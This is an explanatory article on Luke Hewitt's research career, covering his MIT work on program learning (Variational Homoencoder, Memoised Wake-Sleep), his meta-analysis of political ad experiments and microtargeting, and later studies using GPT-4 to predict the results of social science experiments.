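# Luke Hewitt: from computational cognitive science at MIT to research on AI persuasion

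## Graduate work at MIT on learning programs from data, to 2020

Luke Hewitt is a researcher who uses experiments, statistics and AI tools to measure what changes people's beliefs and attitudes. As a doctoral student in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), advised by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, Hewitt worked mostly on AI systems whose conclusions a person can read and check. Hewitt's profile page at the Stanford Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society describes the main focus of that research as "scalable Bayesian methods for explainable AI". Hewitt's thesis, *What's at stake in political messaging?* (2022), instead used survey experiments to study how campaigns persuade voters. Hewitt defended it in December 2021, according to the MIT department's calendar, and is now a Senior Research Fellow at the Stanford center.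 Since 2024, Hewitt has worked on using language models to predict the results of experiments, and on how well AI systems persuade people.

The later work relies on randomized survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to see different messages, or none, and then compare their answers. The treatment effect is the average change in an outcome that a message causes. If 52% of the people who saw an ad support a candidate, against 50% of those who saw nothing, the estimated effect is two percentage points. The standard deviation measures how widely the effects of different ads spread around their average. Part of the measured spread is sampling noise, since a different sample of respondents would have given slightly different answers. A meta-analysis statistically combines many experiments to separate the real differences from the noise. A large language model (LLM)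 is an AI system trained to predict text, which can hold conversations and answer questions.

### A space too large to search

Tenenbaum's group studies how people learn so much from so little. The Simons Foundation's *Josh Tenenbaum* gives the example of young children, who can infer the meaning of a new word from a few relevant experiences. According to MIT CSAIL's *Josh Tenenbaum*, he aims to understand human learning in computational terms and to build systems that come closer to it.

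Much of the group's work uses generative models, which describe how data are produced and so can both explain observed examples and create new ones. In program learning, the explanation is a short program that could have produced the data. The program might be a sequence of pen strokes for a handwritten letter, or a text pattern for a column of dates in a spreadsheet. Programs are an attractive way to represent knowledge because people can read them, a few examples can be enough to infer one, and running one again produces new letters or dates.

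In October 2017 Hewitt gave a talk at MIT on a tension that, according to the abstract on the MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences site, runs through cognitive science and AI. A representation has to be expressive enough to capture the structure of a domain, but searching it has to remain feasible. A drawing model that Hewitt later helped build shows how large the search can be. Its vocabulary is deliberately small, with 64 kinds of pen stroke, but it allows up to ten strokes in a row, which makes more than 10^18 possible drawings. A computer that checked a million of them every second would need about 37,000 years to check them all.

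Hewitt put much of the blame on the "blind, amnesic nature" of general-purpose search algorithms, and contrasted them with the directed way in which people come up with hypotheses and test them. Hewitt proposed using machine learning to improve the search itself, so that researchers could use richer representations. Over the next three years, Hewitt and co-authors tried several versions of this idea in their papers.

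### The Variational Homoencoder

The usual test dataset was Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets that Tenenbaum and two colleagues released in 2015. In its standard task, one-shot classification, a person or model sees a single image of an unfamiliar character and must pick out another example of it from 20 candidates. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reports an error rate of at most 4.5% for people and 3.3% for the program-learning model released with the dataset. However, that model had a lot of built-in knowledge about pens and strokes, and it learned from recordings of people drawing as well as from images. In *The Variational Homoencoder*, Hewitt, Nye and colleagues (2018) asked how well a general-purpose neural network could do by learning from images alone.

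Hewitt and colleagues started from the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that train together. An encoder compresses an image into a code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the amount of information in the code. This method fails when the decoder is very capable. They wanted to use a PixelCNN, a network that generates an image one pixel at a time, based on the pixels already drawn. Such a decoder can learn what characters in general look like without the code, and because using the code is penalized, it learns to ignore the code. It then draws sharp images of the wrong character.

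The Homoencoder makes two changes. The encoder looks at one or a few examples of a character, and the decoder has to produce another example drawn from the same class. A wobble in one particular image is no help with that, so the code has to carry what the examples share. All the members of the class also split the cost of the code, because one code serves them all. If the class X has |X| members, D is the small sample that the encoder sees, and c is the code, then training maximizes, for each image x,

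E[log p(x | c)] − (1/|X|) · KL[q(c; D) ‖ p(c)]

The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the image. The second is a penalty that measures how much the encoder's distribution over codes, q, differs from the default distribution, p.

The PixelCNN version needed both changes to work well. Given five examples of each of 20 unfamiliar characters, it classified 98.8% of new images correctly with both changes, 62.8% with only the shared cost, and 4.9%, no better than guessing, with only the change of target. A weaker decoder scored between 94% and 96% whichever objective it was trained with, so the method's value lay in making the powerful decoder usable.

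The main result on Omniglot was a test loss of 61.22 nats per image, compared with 62.42 for the best earlier model. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to images it has not seen, so lower is better, and one nat less means about 2.7 times the probability. In one-shot classification the model was 95.2% accurate, close to the 96.0% of the best network built only to classify.

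The second figure somewhat overstates the model's ability, because the 20 candidates came from many alphabets, and characters from different alphabets tend to look less alike. Hewitt and colleagues also reported that accuracy fell to 81.3% when all 20 came from the same alphabet, as in the original task. Lake and colleagues compared the resulting error rate of 18.7% with 4.5% for people, while noting that the original task also allows less background training. They found the model's new drawings compelling in some cases and too varied in others, and argued that networks of this kind do not capture how real characters are made. A PixelCNN has no representation of the strokes people use to draw a character.

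### Dividing the search

Explicit programs do have such notions, but they raise the search problem. In *Learning to Infer Program Sketches*, Nye, Hewitt and colleagues (2019) split the search between a neural network and a symbolic procedure. Suppose the task is to find a program that turns the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 into 2, 4, 6. The network may recognize from its training that the program filters a list. It writes that part and leaves a hole for the filtering condition. The symbolic procedure then tries different conditions until the program gives the right output.

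The division makes sense because the two parts have different weaknesses. The symbolic search can check about 3,000 programs a second, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, so it is impractical for long programs. The network takes many milliseconds per candidate, so it can try only hundreds. It can find a long program if the program is predictable, but a single unfamiliar piece can make it fail.

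Earlier systems had fixed in advance which part of the program the network should write, but Nye and colleagues let their system learn this. For each training problem, they drew a random time limit and trained the network to produce the sketch that left as much to the search as the limit allowed. Over many problems, the network learned to produce both detailed and vague sketches. The system achieved the best result to date on AlgoLisp, a set of programming problems described in simple English.

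### Memoised Wake-Sleep

In that work the training data included the correct program for every problem. Hewitt, Le and Tenenbaum (2020), in *Learning to learn generative programs with Memoised Wake-Sleep*, took on the harder case, in which the system sees only the data. It has to find a program for each observation and, at the same time, learn what programs in the domain tend to look like. Their model has three parts:

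- a prior, usually a neural network, which gives the probability of each program before any data come in;
- an evaluator, which gives the probability that a certain program would produce certain data;
- a recognition network, which takes in data and proposes programs.

The wake-sleep algorithm of 1995 is the classic way to train a generative model alongside a recognition network. Algorithms of this family search afresh for an explanation of the data at every training step. This is very wasteful when the explanations are programs, because only a handful of programs may explain a given observation well, and the network may have to guess thousands of times to find one. The algorithm uses that program for one step, discards it, and has to find it again when the same observation next comes up.

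To memoise a computation, in programmers' language, is to store its result for reuse. Memoised Wake-Sleep keeps a small memory of programs for each observation, and one training step goes like this:

1. The algorithm picks an observation, for example five strings from one spreadsheet column.
2. The recognition network proposes some programs for it.
3. The algorithm pools the proposals with the programs already in memory and removes duplicates. It scores each one by its joint probability, p(program, data), which is the prior probability of the program times the probability that the program produces the data. The best few stay in memory.
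4. The algorithm draws one program from memory and replays it. The prior and the evaluator adjust so as to make this program and these data more probable, and the recognition network adjusts so as to propose this program more readily for these data.

In the last step, each program's chance of being replayed is its weight, w, where w ∝ p(program, data). For example, a memory with room for two programs might hold ones with joint probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001. Dividing each by their total, 0.004, gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the recognition network then proposes a program with a joint probability of 0.002, the new program replaces the less probable of the two. The total rises to 0.005, and the weights become 0.6 and 0.4.

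Hewitt and colleagues prove that both replacing a program and reweighting the memory bring it closer to the correct distribution over programs given the data. The quantity to minimize is the sum of w · log(w / p(program, data)) over the programs in memory. In the example, it starts at 5.52. Swapping in the new program while keeping the old weights lowers it to 5.35, and updating the weights lowers it to 5.30. The memory can only improve while the model stays fixed, but the model changes during training, so the algorithm rescores the stored programs each time it returns to an observation.

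This partly fixes the amnesia that Hewitt had complained of in 2017, because the method needs to find a good program only once. The paper's supplement compares this to human vision, using a well-known puzzle picture of a dalmatian among blotches. The dog is very hard to see the first time and very easy afterwards, as though the viewer had stored the result of the search.

The most realistic test used 1,500 text concepts, such as dates, phone numbers and product codes, which the team collected from spreadsheet columns in public GitHub repositories. Each concept had five strings for training and five for testing. The programs were regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns, with probabilities attached so that they could generate strings as well as match them. The two rival algorithms, Reweighted Wake-Sleep and VIMCO, trained the same model. Both draw several programs from the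 recognition network at every step, then discard them all. The losses below are in nats, on held-out data, averaged over three runs.

| Evaluations of p(program, data) per step | Memoised Wake-Sleep | Reweighted Wake-Sleep | VIMCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.1 | 87.1 | 97.5 |
| 3 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| 5 | 82.8 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| 10 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 83.5 |

With two evaluations per step, Memoised Wake-Sleep keeps one program in memory for each concept, and the network proposes one alternative. Its loss of 84.1 is still lower than Reweighted Wake-Sleep achieved with ten evaluations. Hewitt and colleagues report a fivefold reduction in evaluations. This slightly overstates the reduction relative to VIMCO, which reached 83.5 with ten evaluations, because Memoised Wake-Sleep needed three to beat that. The advantage also shrinks as the number of evaluations increases, and at ten, Memoised Wake-Sleep's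 loss is one nat lower than VIMCO's.

The three algorithms' patterns differ more than one would expect from their losses. Given strings such as -G-T- and -N-M-K-, Memoised Wake-Sleep inferred a hyphen, a capital and a hyphen, followed by one or more repeats of a capital and a hyphen. It was the only one of the three to use a repeated group or an either/or choice. The others mostly found flat templates, which are enough for an email address in which only three digits vary. The trained model also generated new concepts that look as if they came from a spreadsheet, such as a series of codes that begins #57EP, #11UW.

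Results in other domains were uneven. On Omniglot, with the stroke-based drawing model, Memoised Wake-Sleep had a clear lead at three evaluations per step (0.311 bits per pixel, against 0.363 and 0.361) but almost none at 40 (0.316, against 0.322 and 0.319). The largest gains came on images that a hidden rule generates column by column, with a 2% chance of error in each pixel. The task was to estimate that error rate. Inferring the wrong rule distorts the estimate, because the model then treats the mismatch as noise. On the harder version, with two evaluations, the estimate from Memoised Wake-Sleep was off by 1.24 on the paper's scale, and those from the other two methods by 10.27 and 5.98.

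The recognition network can learn either from replayed programs, as in step 4, or from "fantasies", which are programs and data sampled from the generative model. Training on fantasies gave better results on the text concepts at two evaluations, with a loss of 82.5, but much worse results on the harder images, with an error of 5.98 compared with 1.24 for replay. The team preferred replay, which is also faster.

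### Limits and later uses

The method works only when the hidden variables are discrete, like the symbols of a program, so it cannot handle a program that also contains adjustable real numbers, such as the exact position of an object in a scene. Le, Collins and colleagues (2021), with Hewitt as third author, explain in *Hybrid Memoised Wake-Sleep* that two proposals for a continuous value almost never coincide, so the memory would fill up with near-copies of the single best answer. Their extension stores only the discrete part and uses a second recognition network to sample the continuous values. It outperformed the same two rival algorithms on time series and three-dimensional scenes.

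Memory is the other limit, because the algorithm keeps a separate set of programs for every observation and storage grows in proportion to the dataset. According to the 2020 paper, the extra storage is negligible in practice because the recognition network needs fewer samples, but Le and colleagues say it can be prohibitive for large datasets. A small memory is also accurate only if a few programs account for nearly all the probability. That is plausible for text patterns, but a memory of five programs will misrepresent cases where hundreds of explanations are about equally good.

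Hewitt had a smaller part in DreamCoder, a more ambitious system from the same group, as seventh of nine authors (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020). DreamCoder learns to write programs. It looks for fragments that recur in its own solutions and adds them to its programming language as new commands, which makes later programs shorter and easier to find. Some of its tasks involved text patterns from spreadsheet columns, using data that the paper credits to Hewitt and Tenenbaum.

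LLMs have since replaced these systems, which needed a recognition network trained for each domain. An LLM trained on large amounts of code can propose programs straight from examples or from a description in plain English. The idea of the memory carried over to LLMs. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023), from Google, uses it to train a model to reason step by step, and cites the 2020 paper as one of its sources. The hidden variable is now the written reasoning between a question and its answer, rather than a program. The method stores one piece of reasoning for each training question and has the model write a new one. If the new one leads to the correct answer, it replaces the old one, and the model trains on whatever correct reasoning is then in memory. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, this worked better than training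 on reasoning that people had written.

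## Measuring what persuades voters, 2020 to 2024

Hewitt worked from May to November 2020 at Swayable, a company that tests political ads before campaigns run them, according to a footnote in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* by Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024). Hewitt defended the thesis in December 2021, with Tenenbaum still the adviser. Neither the thesis abstract nor Hewitt's Stanford profile gives a reason for the move from program learning to politics.

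The thesis starts from a puzzle. Campaigns spend billions of dollars on persuasion, yet studies often find that it has only "minimal effects". Hewitt used large online survey experiments, covering several elections and policy issues, and drew four conclusions:

1. Messages from real campaigns do little on average, but they vary widely. One may be many times as effective as another with the same goal.
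2. None of the many theories about persuasive messages can reliably tell the strong ones from the weak ones.
3. Tailoring messages to subgroups on the basis of theory is unreliable. Moral reframing, which restates a position in terms of the audience's own values, had mixed results across issues.
4. Online experiments can measure persuasion even where theory cannot predict it. They pick up lasting changes in attitude, and not just a brief effect of having the topic in mind.

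Hewitt concluded from this that studies of political communication should span several issues, because what works on one may fail on another, and the findings of single-case studies will contradict each other. He also thought scholars should study how campaigns' own experiments affect elections, as well as using them as a source of data.

The thesis included what the Stanford Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society describes as the largest meta-analysis to date of randomized trials of political ads. Hewitt conducted the meta-analysis with the political scientists David Broockman of the University of California, Berkeley, and Alexander Coppock of Yale, and the psychologist Ben Tappin. The team published its study of Swayable's archive in the *American Political Science Review* in 2024.

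### Swayable's archive

The archive holds 146 experiments from 2018 and 2020, in which 51 campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. For each experiment, a campaign uploaded an average of about four videos and specified which voters it wanted to reach. Swayable recruited people online and randomly showed each person either one of the ads or a placebo, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate, how favorable they felt toward the candidate, or both.

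Hewitt and colleagues rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 100, so an effect of one percentage point on vote choice is a one-point shift in the average rating. It does not mean that one voter in a hundred changed sides. The results were similar when the team converted the ratings into vote shares.

Campaigns usually keep such experiments private. A campaign may hide a failed ad to avoid embarrassment, or a successful one to keep it from opponents, and researchers often don't write up tests that showed no effect. Averages from published experiments can therefore mislead, a problem known as publication bias. Here the team had every Swayable experiment on video ads for or against a candidate, and permission to publish whatever it found. Neither the company nor its clients could pick experiments by their results. One kind of selection remains, because the data exclude ideas that campaigns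 discarded before making them into ads.

This kind of testing had become routine by the end of the period. Swayable worked for Democrats in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and 20 of the 36 closest in 2022. Several other companies offer the same service.

### How much ads differ

The meta-analysis estimates how much the ads' true effects vary by subtracting the variance due to sampling noise from the total variance of the estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimates for many ads have a standard deviation of 1.12 points, and that each has a standard error of 1.0, meaning that it typically misses the true effect by about a point. Variance is the standard deviation squared, so the total variance is 1.25, and noise accounts for 1.00 of it. That leaves 0.25 for real differences between ads, or a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

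The actual model also accounts for all the ads in an experiment sharing one placebo group. If that group happens to be unusually friendly to the candidate, every ad looks weaker than it is. To check the method, the team simulated ads with identical true effects. The test for real differences gave a false alarm about 5% of the time, as it should.

The table gives the results for vote choice, in percentage points. "Down-ballot" races are those for offices below the presidency. The last column shows where about two thirds of ads would fall if true effects follow a bell curve.

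| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | Middle two thirds of ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 down-ballot | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 3.8 |
| 2020 down-ballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

On average, the standard deviation is about half the mean effect (a ratio of 0.51), so ads that are 50% better or worse than average are common. The article calls this variation small but politically meaningful, which sounds more cautious than "many times more effective" in the thesis, but both descriptions fit the numbers. In the 2020 down-ballot races, an ad one standard deviation above average was about 2.4 times as effective as an ad one below, and an ad two standard deviations above was eleven times as effective as an ad two below.

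### Theories of persuasion

Campaigns would not need to test their ads if they could recognize the better ones by looking at them. Hewitt and colleagues searched academic research and Swayable's notes on client meetings for ideas about what makes an ad work. Academics have looked at whether an ad is positive or negative, who delivers the message, whether it contains new facts, and whether it arouses anger or enthusiasm. Campaigners wondered about cheap-looking production, whether to ask explicitly for a vote, and how "pushy" an ad can be before it puts people off.

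Student research assistants rated the ads on these features, with three ratings for each 2018 video and two for each 2020 video. The team then tested whether ads with a given feature had larger effects, separately for each type of election and each of the two outcomes.

The results were inconsistent. In 39 comparisons across elections, only one feature had a statistically significant effect in the same direction every time. Pushier ads made people more favorable to the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but they did not reliably change vote choice. Lempinen (2024), in *Deep data—and big money—are driving a new era in political advertising*, reports that ads about issues did well in the 2018 congressional races but had no such advantage in 2020, and that a female messenger made a difference in the contest between Trump and Biden but not further down the ballot.

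Hewitt and colleagues attribute this to the changing context of campaigns. Whether an ad should stress a candidate's experience or policies may depend on which the opponent has just attacked. Broockman told Lempinen that the answer "basically changes all the time".

The test was demanding, because a modest but real pattern can easily be significant in one set of ads and miss the threshold in another, and because raters often disagreed about subjective features, especially pushiness. However, the team found the same inconsistency among features that raters agreed on, such as the messenger's gender. Within a single election, the main features together explained between none and about a third of the variation in effects, depending on the election and the outcome. But a campaign has to choose its ads before it knows which patterns will hold that year. The features were also not randomly assigned,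 so the study cannot rule out that changing only one of them, such as an ad's tone, would have a consistent effect.

Lempinen also reports that an earlier article that Broockman co-authored found that campaign experts generally have poor intuitions about how to persuade.

### What a test is worth

The value of testing depends on how much ads differ in their effects and how precisely a campaign can measure those effects. In the 2020 down-ballot figures, for example, the mean effect was 1.2 points and the standard deviation was 0.5. If a campaign made five ads and their effects followed a normal distribution with those values, the best ad would be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With perfect testing, the campaign would run that ad, which would have an average effect of about 1.8 points.

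If each estimate has a standard error of 1.0, the campaign will often pick an ad that tested well by luck, and the true effect of its choice will average about 1.46 points. The ad's estimated effect will average 2.5 points, much higher than its true effect, because the campaign chose it partly for its luck. Even this noisy test improves the ad's true effect by 22%.

Whether the improvement is worth paying for depends on the budget. Hewitt and colleagues use a figure from earlier research of $200 in advertising per vote gained. In the same illustration, a campaign with $1 million could run an untested ad and gain 5,000 votes. If it spent $100,000 on the noisy test and the rest on the winning ad, it would gain about 5,475. A campaign with $5 million would gain 25,000 votes without the test and about 29,800 with it, and the test would still cost $100,000. The net gain from testing is about ten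 times as large for the richer campaign because that campaign shows the winning ad to far more people.

The article's simulations do this in more detail, for media budgets from $500,000 to $5 million. They vary how many ads the campaign makes and how many people it tests them on, with 10,000 simulated experiments for each combination. Given how much the team found ads to differ, campaigns should spend about 10% to 13% of their media budgets on testing, whereas they should spend nothing on it if ads hardly differed. With this testing, richer campaigns pay around $50 less for each vote than small ones. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments increase the influence of money in elections, because rich campaigns can already buy more advertising and testing also gets them more votes per dollar.

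Broockman told Lempinen that campaigns can "easily double the effectiveness of their advertising spending". That is plausible for a year like 2018, when a campaign that tested ten ads perfectly would have found one about twice as effective as the average. Ads varied less in effectiveness in the 2020 down-ballot races, so a campaign would have had to make and perfectly test more than 50 to find one that good.

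### Limits of the evidence

Survey respondents are shown an ad and answer questions straight afterwards, while people at home may ignore it or forget it by election day. Hewitt and colleagues accept that their estimates are probably much larger than the effects in a real campaign. Their simulations therefore take the average effect from earlier research on real advertising, at $200 per vote, and use the survey data only for the relative differences between ads.

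This works if all effects shrink in roughly the same proportion outside the survey. The team says that, to its knowledge, nobody has tested this assumption, because doing so would mean measuring many ads in the field. As indirect support, it cites a review by O'Keefe, which found that the messages that persuade best in surveys also tend to change behavior most. The team also reanalyzed other studies and found that policy ads that did well in one test tended to do well again six months later.

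The assumption seems safer for television, where campaigns pay for an audience, than for online content that people can scroll past. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, a later essay, argues that studies which show people messages neglect how many would have seen them outside the study. The most persuasive video in a survey could persuade fewer people online than other videos if few would choose to watch it.

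For most of the surveys, the archive also has no record of people who saw a video and then left. If an ad drove away the candidate's opponents, it would look persuasive even if it changed no one's mind. Swayable's engineers reconstructed the missing records for 22 of the 2020 surveys. In those, about 4% of people dropped out after seeing a video. Which video they saw had a significant effect on dropping out in only one survey, about as many as chance would produce.

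Another problem with the 2018 data is that the analysis leaves out people who answered "no opinion", which some questions allowed. People in the placebo group chose that answer more often, probably because they had not heard of the candidates. Since this affects all the ads in an experiment about equally, it could distort the 2018 average of 2.3 points more than the differences between ads.

All the ads were videos for American elections that supported Democrats or attacked Republicans. Hewitt and his coauthors respond that only new studies can show whether the results hold elsewhere, and that they expect what persuades people to vary with the context anyway. Their advice on budgets depends on how much the ads' effects vary, and that amount may not carry over to other settings. Within the archive, the ratio of the effects' standard deviation to their mean was lower in 2020 than in 2018.

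The finding that campaigns should spend more on testing benefits companies that sell it. Three of the eight authors worked at Swayable, and a fourth declared a financial interest in it. Hewitt was a former employee, and he and Tappin had founded a public opinion research organization. However, Swayable gave the raw data to Hewitt, Broockman, Coppock and Tappin, who analyzed them independently. They filed one plan before the 2018 analysis and a second before looking at the 2020 data, and another researcher verified the results. These measures make selective reporting less likely, but they cannot make up for records that the company never kept.

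### Targeting

Tappin, Hewitt and three MIT researchers, Chloe Wittenberg, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, asked how much a campaign gains by showing different ads to different people instead of showing everyone the single best ad. Rand is a cognitive scientist who has worked with Tappin and Hewitt on several projects. Tappin, now at the London School of Economics, began a doctorate on religious belief in 2015 and turned to politics after the Brexit vote and Trump's election, according to LSE's *Dr Ben Tappin* (2025). In a 2023 study, Tappin and other colleagues found that arguments moved people about as much whether or not they had just learned that their own party's leader disagreed.

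The team's paper, *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, reports survey experiments from 2022. MIT News' *Study* describes two phases. In the first, more than 23,000 people watched one of many video ads, or read only basic information, about either an immigration bill (the US Citizenship Act of 2021) or a universal basic income. A machine-learning model used the results to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person. In the second, more than 5,000 new people saw a random ad, the best-performing ad overall, or the ad the model chose for them based on one to four personal characteristics.

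Targeting by one characteristic, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. Using more characteristics added nothing. One likely reason is that every extra characteristic divides the test audience into smaller groups, which makes the estimates for each group less reliable. Rand concluded that targeting is often a good idea but "clearly not mind control", and pointed out that an online shop finds out whether its ads led to sales, while a campaign rarely learns how anyone voted. A later study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from messages customized by an AI system.

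The 70% is an average, and the benefit differed substantially between the two policies. It was smaller still in a second experiment, where the campaign could also choose which issue to raise with each person. *Political micro targeting peril or fizzer*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the paper as finding no evidence that this targeting beat showing everyone "a single, high-quality (pretested) ad", although it did beat a naive strategy.

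The thesis found tailoring unreliable when theory was used to predict which messages suit which people. The gain from targeting in this study came from a model that learned those differences from an experiment. Targeting can help only if the groups rank the ads differently. Suppose ad A moves Democrats by three points and Republicans by two, and ad B moves them by two and one, respectively. Both groups respond more to A, so showing them different ads gains nothing. If B instead moved Republicans by three points, showing them B would gain one point over showing them A. Hewitt and Tappin devoted a separate paper to such differences in ranking, *Rank-heterogeneous effects of political messages*.

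### Rhetorical and the Mercury Project

Hewitt is also co-founder and director of Rhetorical, a research collective that helps public communication campaigns run experiments on their messages. Rhetorical collects many messages and tests them, which is useful when nobody can predict the best one. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Crowdvocate* (2024), an organization can sponsor a tournament on Rhetorical's platform, Crowdvocate, by choosing an audience and the attitude or belief it wants to change. Hundreds of users then compete for prize money to write the most effective message. Rhetorical compares the entries in adaptive randomized experiments, which can show promising messages to more respondents as results come in. This reduces noise in the comparison that matters most, between the leading messages.

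Hewitt, Tappin and Rand applied similar ideas to public health in the Mercury Project, a consortium that the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) set up to find cost-effective ways of increasing demand for vaccines. SSRC (2022) announced the consortium's first 12 teams that August. Hewitt was a co-principal investigator of one team, which planned to work with grassroots organizations in Brazil, Mexico and the United States. Members of these organizations would rewrite Covid-19 messages by government and public health experts to appeal to their peers, and the researchers would compare the new versions with the originals.

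SSRC's *Mercury Project research consortium at a glance* describes the project's premise as the idea that health messages persuade better when members of a person's own group tailor and deliver them. Hewitt's thesis gives some reason to doubt that this is generally true. The project was designed to test the idea in surveys and in randomized trials on Facebook and YouTube, where people can scroll past a message. The outcomes listed in SSRC's *Mercury Project Research Framework* (2022) are whether people intend to get vaccinated and whether they share accurate information. Unlike several other teams in the consortium, this team did not plan to measure vaccination itself.

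## Predicting experimental results with language models at Stanford, 2024 to 2026

Hewitt collaborates with Stanford's Politics and Social Change Lab, according to the Stanford Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society. Robb Willer, a professor of sociology, psychology and business, directs the lab and also runs the university's AI for Public Benefit Lab. Willer says the AI lab's research includes forecasting the results of experiments.

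The psychologists Ashwini Ashokkumar and Isaias Ghezae joined them in this work. Ashokkumar came to Willer's group as a postdoctoral fellow in 2021, according to the Politics and Social Change Lab, and Ghezae is a doctoral student. Both are now at Harvard, according to the AI for Public Benefit Lab's *People* page. Ghezae's publication list marks Ashokkumar's and Hewitt's names with asterisks, which usually indicate equal contribution.

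Hewitt's research on political ads had found that no theory reliably predicted which message would be stronger, so campaigns had to test their messages on people. An LLM might do better than the theories, because its training text includes a great deal of what Americans have written about politics, health and each other, and it might have learned patterns that no theory describes. If it could predict which messages would work, a health agency with 200 drafts could use it to screen them all cheaply and test only the ten most promising on people.

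### Simulated participants

The team's method imitates a randomized survey experiment, with OpenAI's GPT-4 standing in for the respondents:

1. The researchers give GPT-4 a demographic profile of an imaginary American, the text that one group of participants saw, and the survey question.
2. GPT-4 estimates how that person would answer.
3. The researchers repeat this for every condition of the experiment, with many profiles that together resemble the US population.
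4. They average the simulated answers in each condition and subtract the control group's average from the average for each message. The difference is the predicted treatment effect.

Suppose GPT-4 simulates three people rating their support for a policy from 0 to 100. After reading a message, they answer 55, 62 and 48, an average of 55. Without it, they answer 50, 58 and 45, an average of 51. The researchers take the difference, four points, as the predicted effect instead of asking GPT-4 how persuasive the message is.

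To test how accurate such predictions are, the team collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples. The original researchers had preregistered all of them, filing their plans in advance.

### From the working paper to *Nature*

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues released their first results in August 2024 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, based on 476 effects measured on 105,165 participants. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together along a straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

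The final version appeared in *Nature* in July 2026 as *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, with Ashokkumar as first author. It still has 70 experiments, but now 469 effects and 119,330 participants, so the figure of 0.85 comes from an earlier dataset. In the abstract, the team calls the new correlation strong but gives no number. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalyzed the team's released data in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* and report a correlation of 0.81. It covers only the 156 comparisons, from 51 of the experiments, about which the original researchers had a hypothesis.

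A model that had read about an experiment could repeat the result instead of predicting it, so the team looked separately at studies that were not yet published or online when GPT-4's training data ended. In the working paper, the correlation for these studies was 0.90, slightly higher than for the whole archive, and it remained high in the *Nature* version. Miller (2025) reports in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, an article for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), that Hewitt said many people would have expected the model to succeed on experiments from its training data and fail on new ones. GPT-4 had probably read about similar earlier experiments, but a human expert would draw on those too. Correlations were also high for prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

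The team also collected forecasts from people. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled human forecasts, a fairly demanding standard because individual errors partly cancel out in an average. In the working paper, the team had made a stronger claim, describing GPT-4 as "equaling or surpassing" the human forecasters. Steve Bickley, of the School of Economics and Finance at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone. This is presumably because the two make somewhat different mistakes.

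GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with results in megastudies, which test many treatments for the same purpose side by side, than in the main archive, though the correlations were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. One megastudy from Willer's lab, co-authored by Ghezae, tested 25 treatments for reducing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes on 32,059 people. The *Nature* article covers 15 megastudies with 606 effects, up from nine with 346 in the working paper.

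The megastudies may be the more relevant test for a campaign, which already knows its topic and needs to choose a message. In an archive that mixes many subjects, a model can do well just by predicting how easily people change their minds on each subject. Suppose three messages on one topic have true effects of 9, 10 and 11 points, and three on another have effects of 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 10 for every message on the first topic and 2 for every message on the second achieves a correlation of 0.98, but it can't help a campaign choose between messages on either topic. Even a model that matches the experts may not be good enough for that, given the earlier finding that campaign professionals have poor intuitions about persuasion.

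### The size of the effects

According to Bickley, GPT-4 systematically predicted effects about twice as large as they were. Correlation is not affected by this kind of error. If three messages have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the predictions are off by 1, 2 and 3 points. Predicting zero every time, which requires no knowledge, would produce errors of the same size.

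The real data are similar to this example. GPT-4's predictions contained a lot of information about the effects, but on the wrong scale. Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4's mean squared error was only 10% lower than that of a forecaster that always predicts zero. When they rescaled the predictions for each study by a factor estimated from the other studies, the error fell to 66% below that of the zero forecast.

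Shao and colleagues also counted how often a prediction matched the human result to within 0.2 standard deviations, allowing for the uncertainty in both. GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons, and the zero forecast passed on 72. Many true effects are so small that zero is a good guess, so the informative comparisons are the 84 where zero failed. GPT-4 passed on 16 of those, whereas an equally noisy model that did not respond to the treatments would have passed on one or two.

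The exaggeration does not matter for ranking messages, since halving every prediction leaves the order unchanged. But it can lead researchers to recruit too few participants for a study. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who expects an effect of four points when the true effect is two will recruit a quarter of the people required.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

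People who use simulated participants often have no experiment to check them against, so they check whether the simulated answers look like real ones. In April 2026, Li and Ji argued in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* that passing this check is little evidence that a model can estimate treatment effects.

If a model overstates support by ten points both with and without the message, the errors cancel and its predicted effect is exactly right. If it is two points too high with the message and two points too low without it, its answers look realistic but its predicted effect is off by four points.

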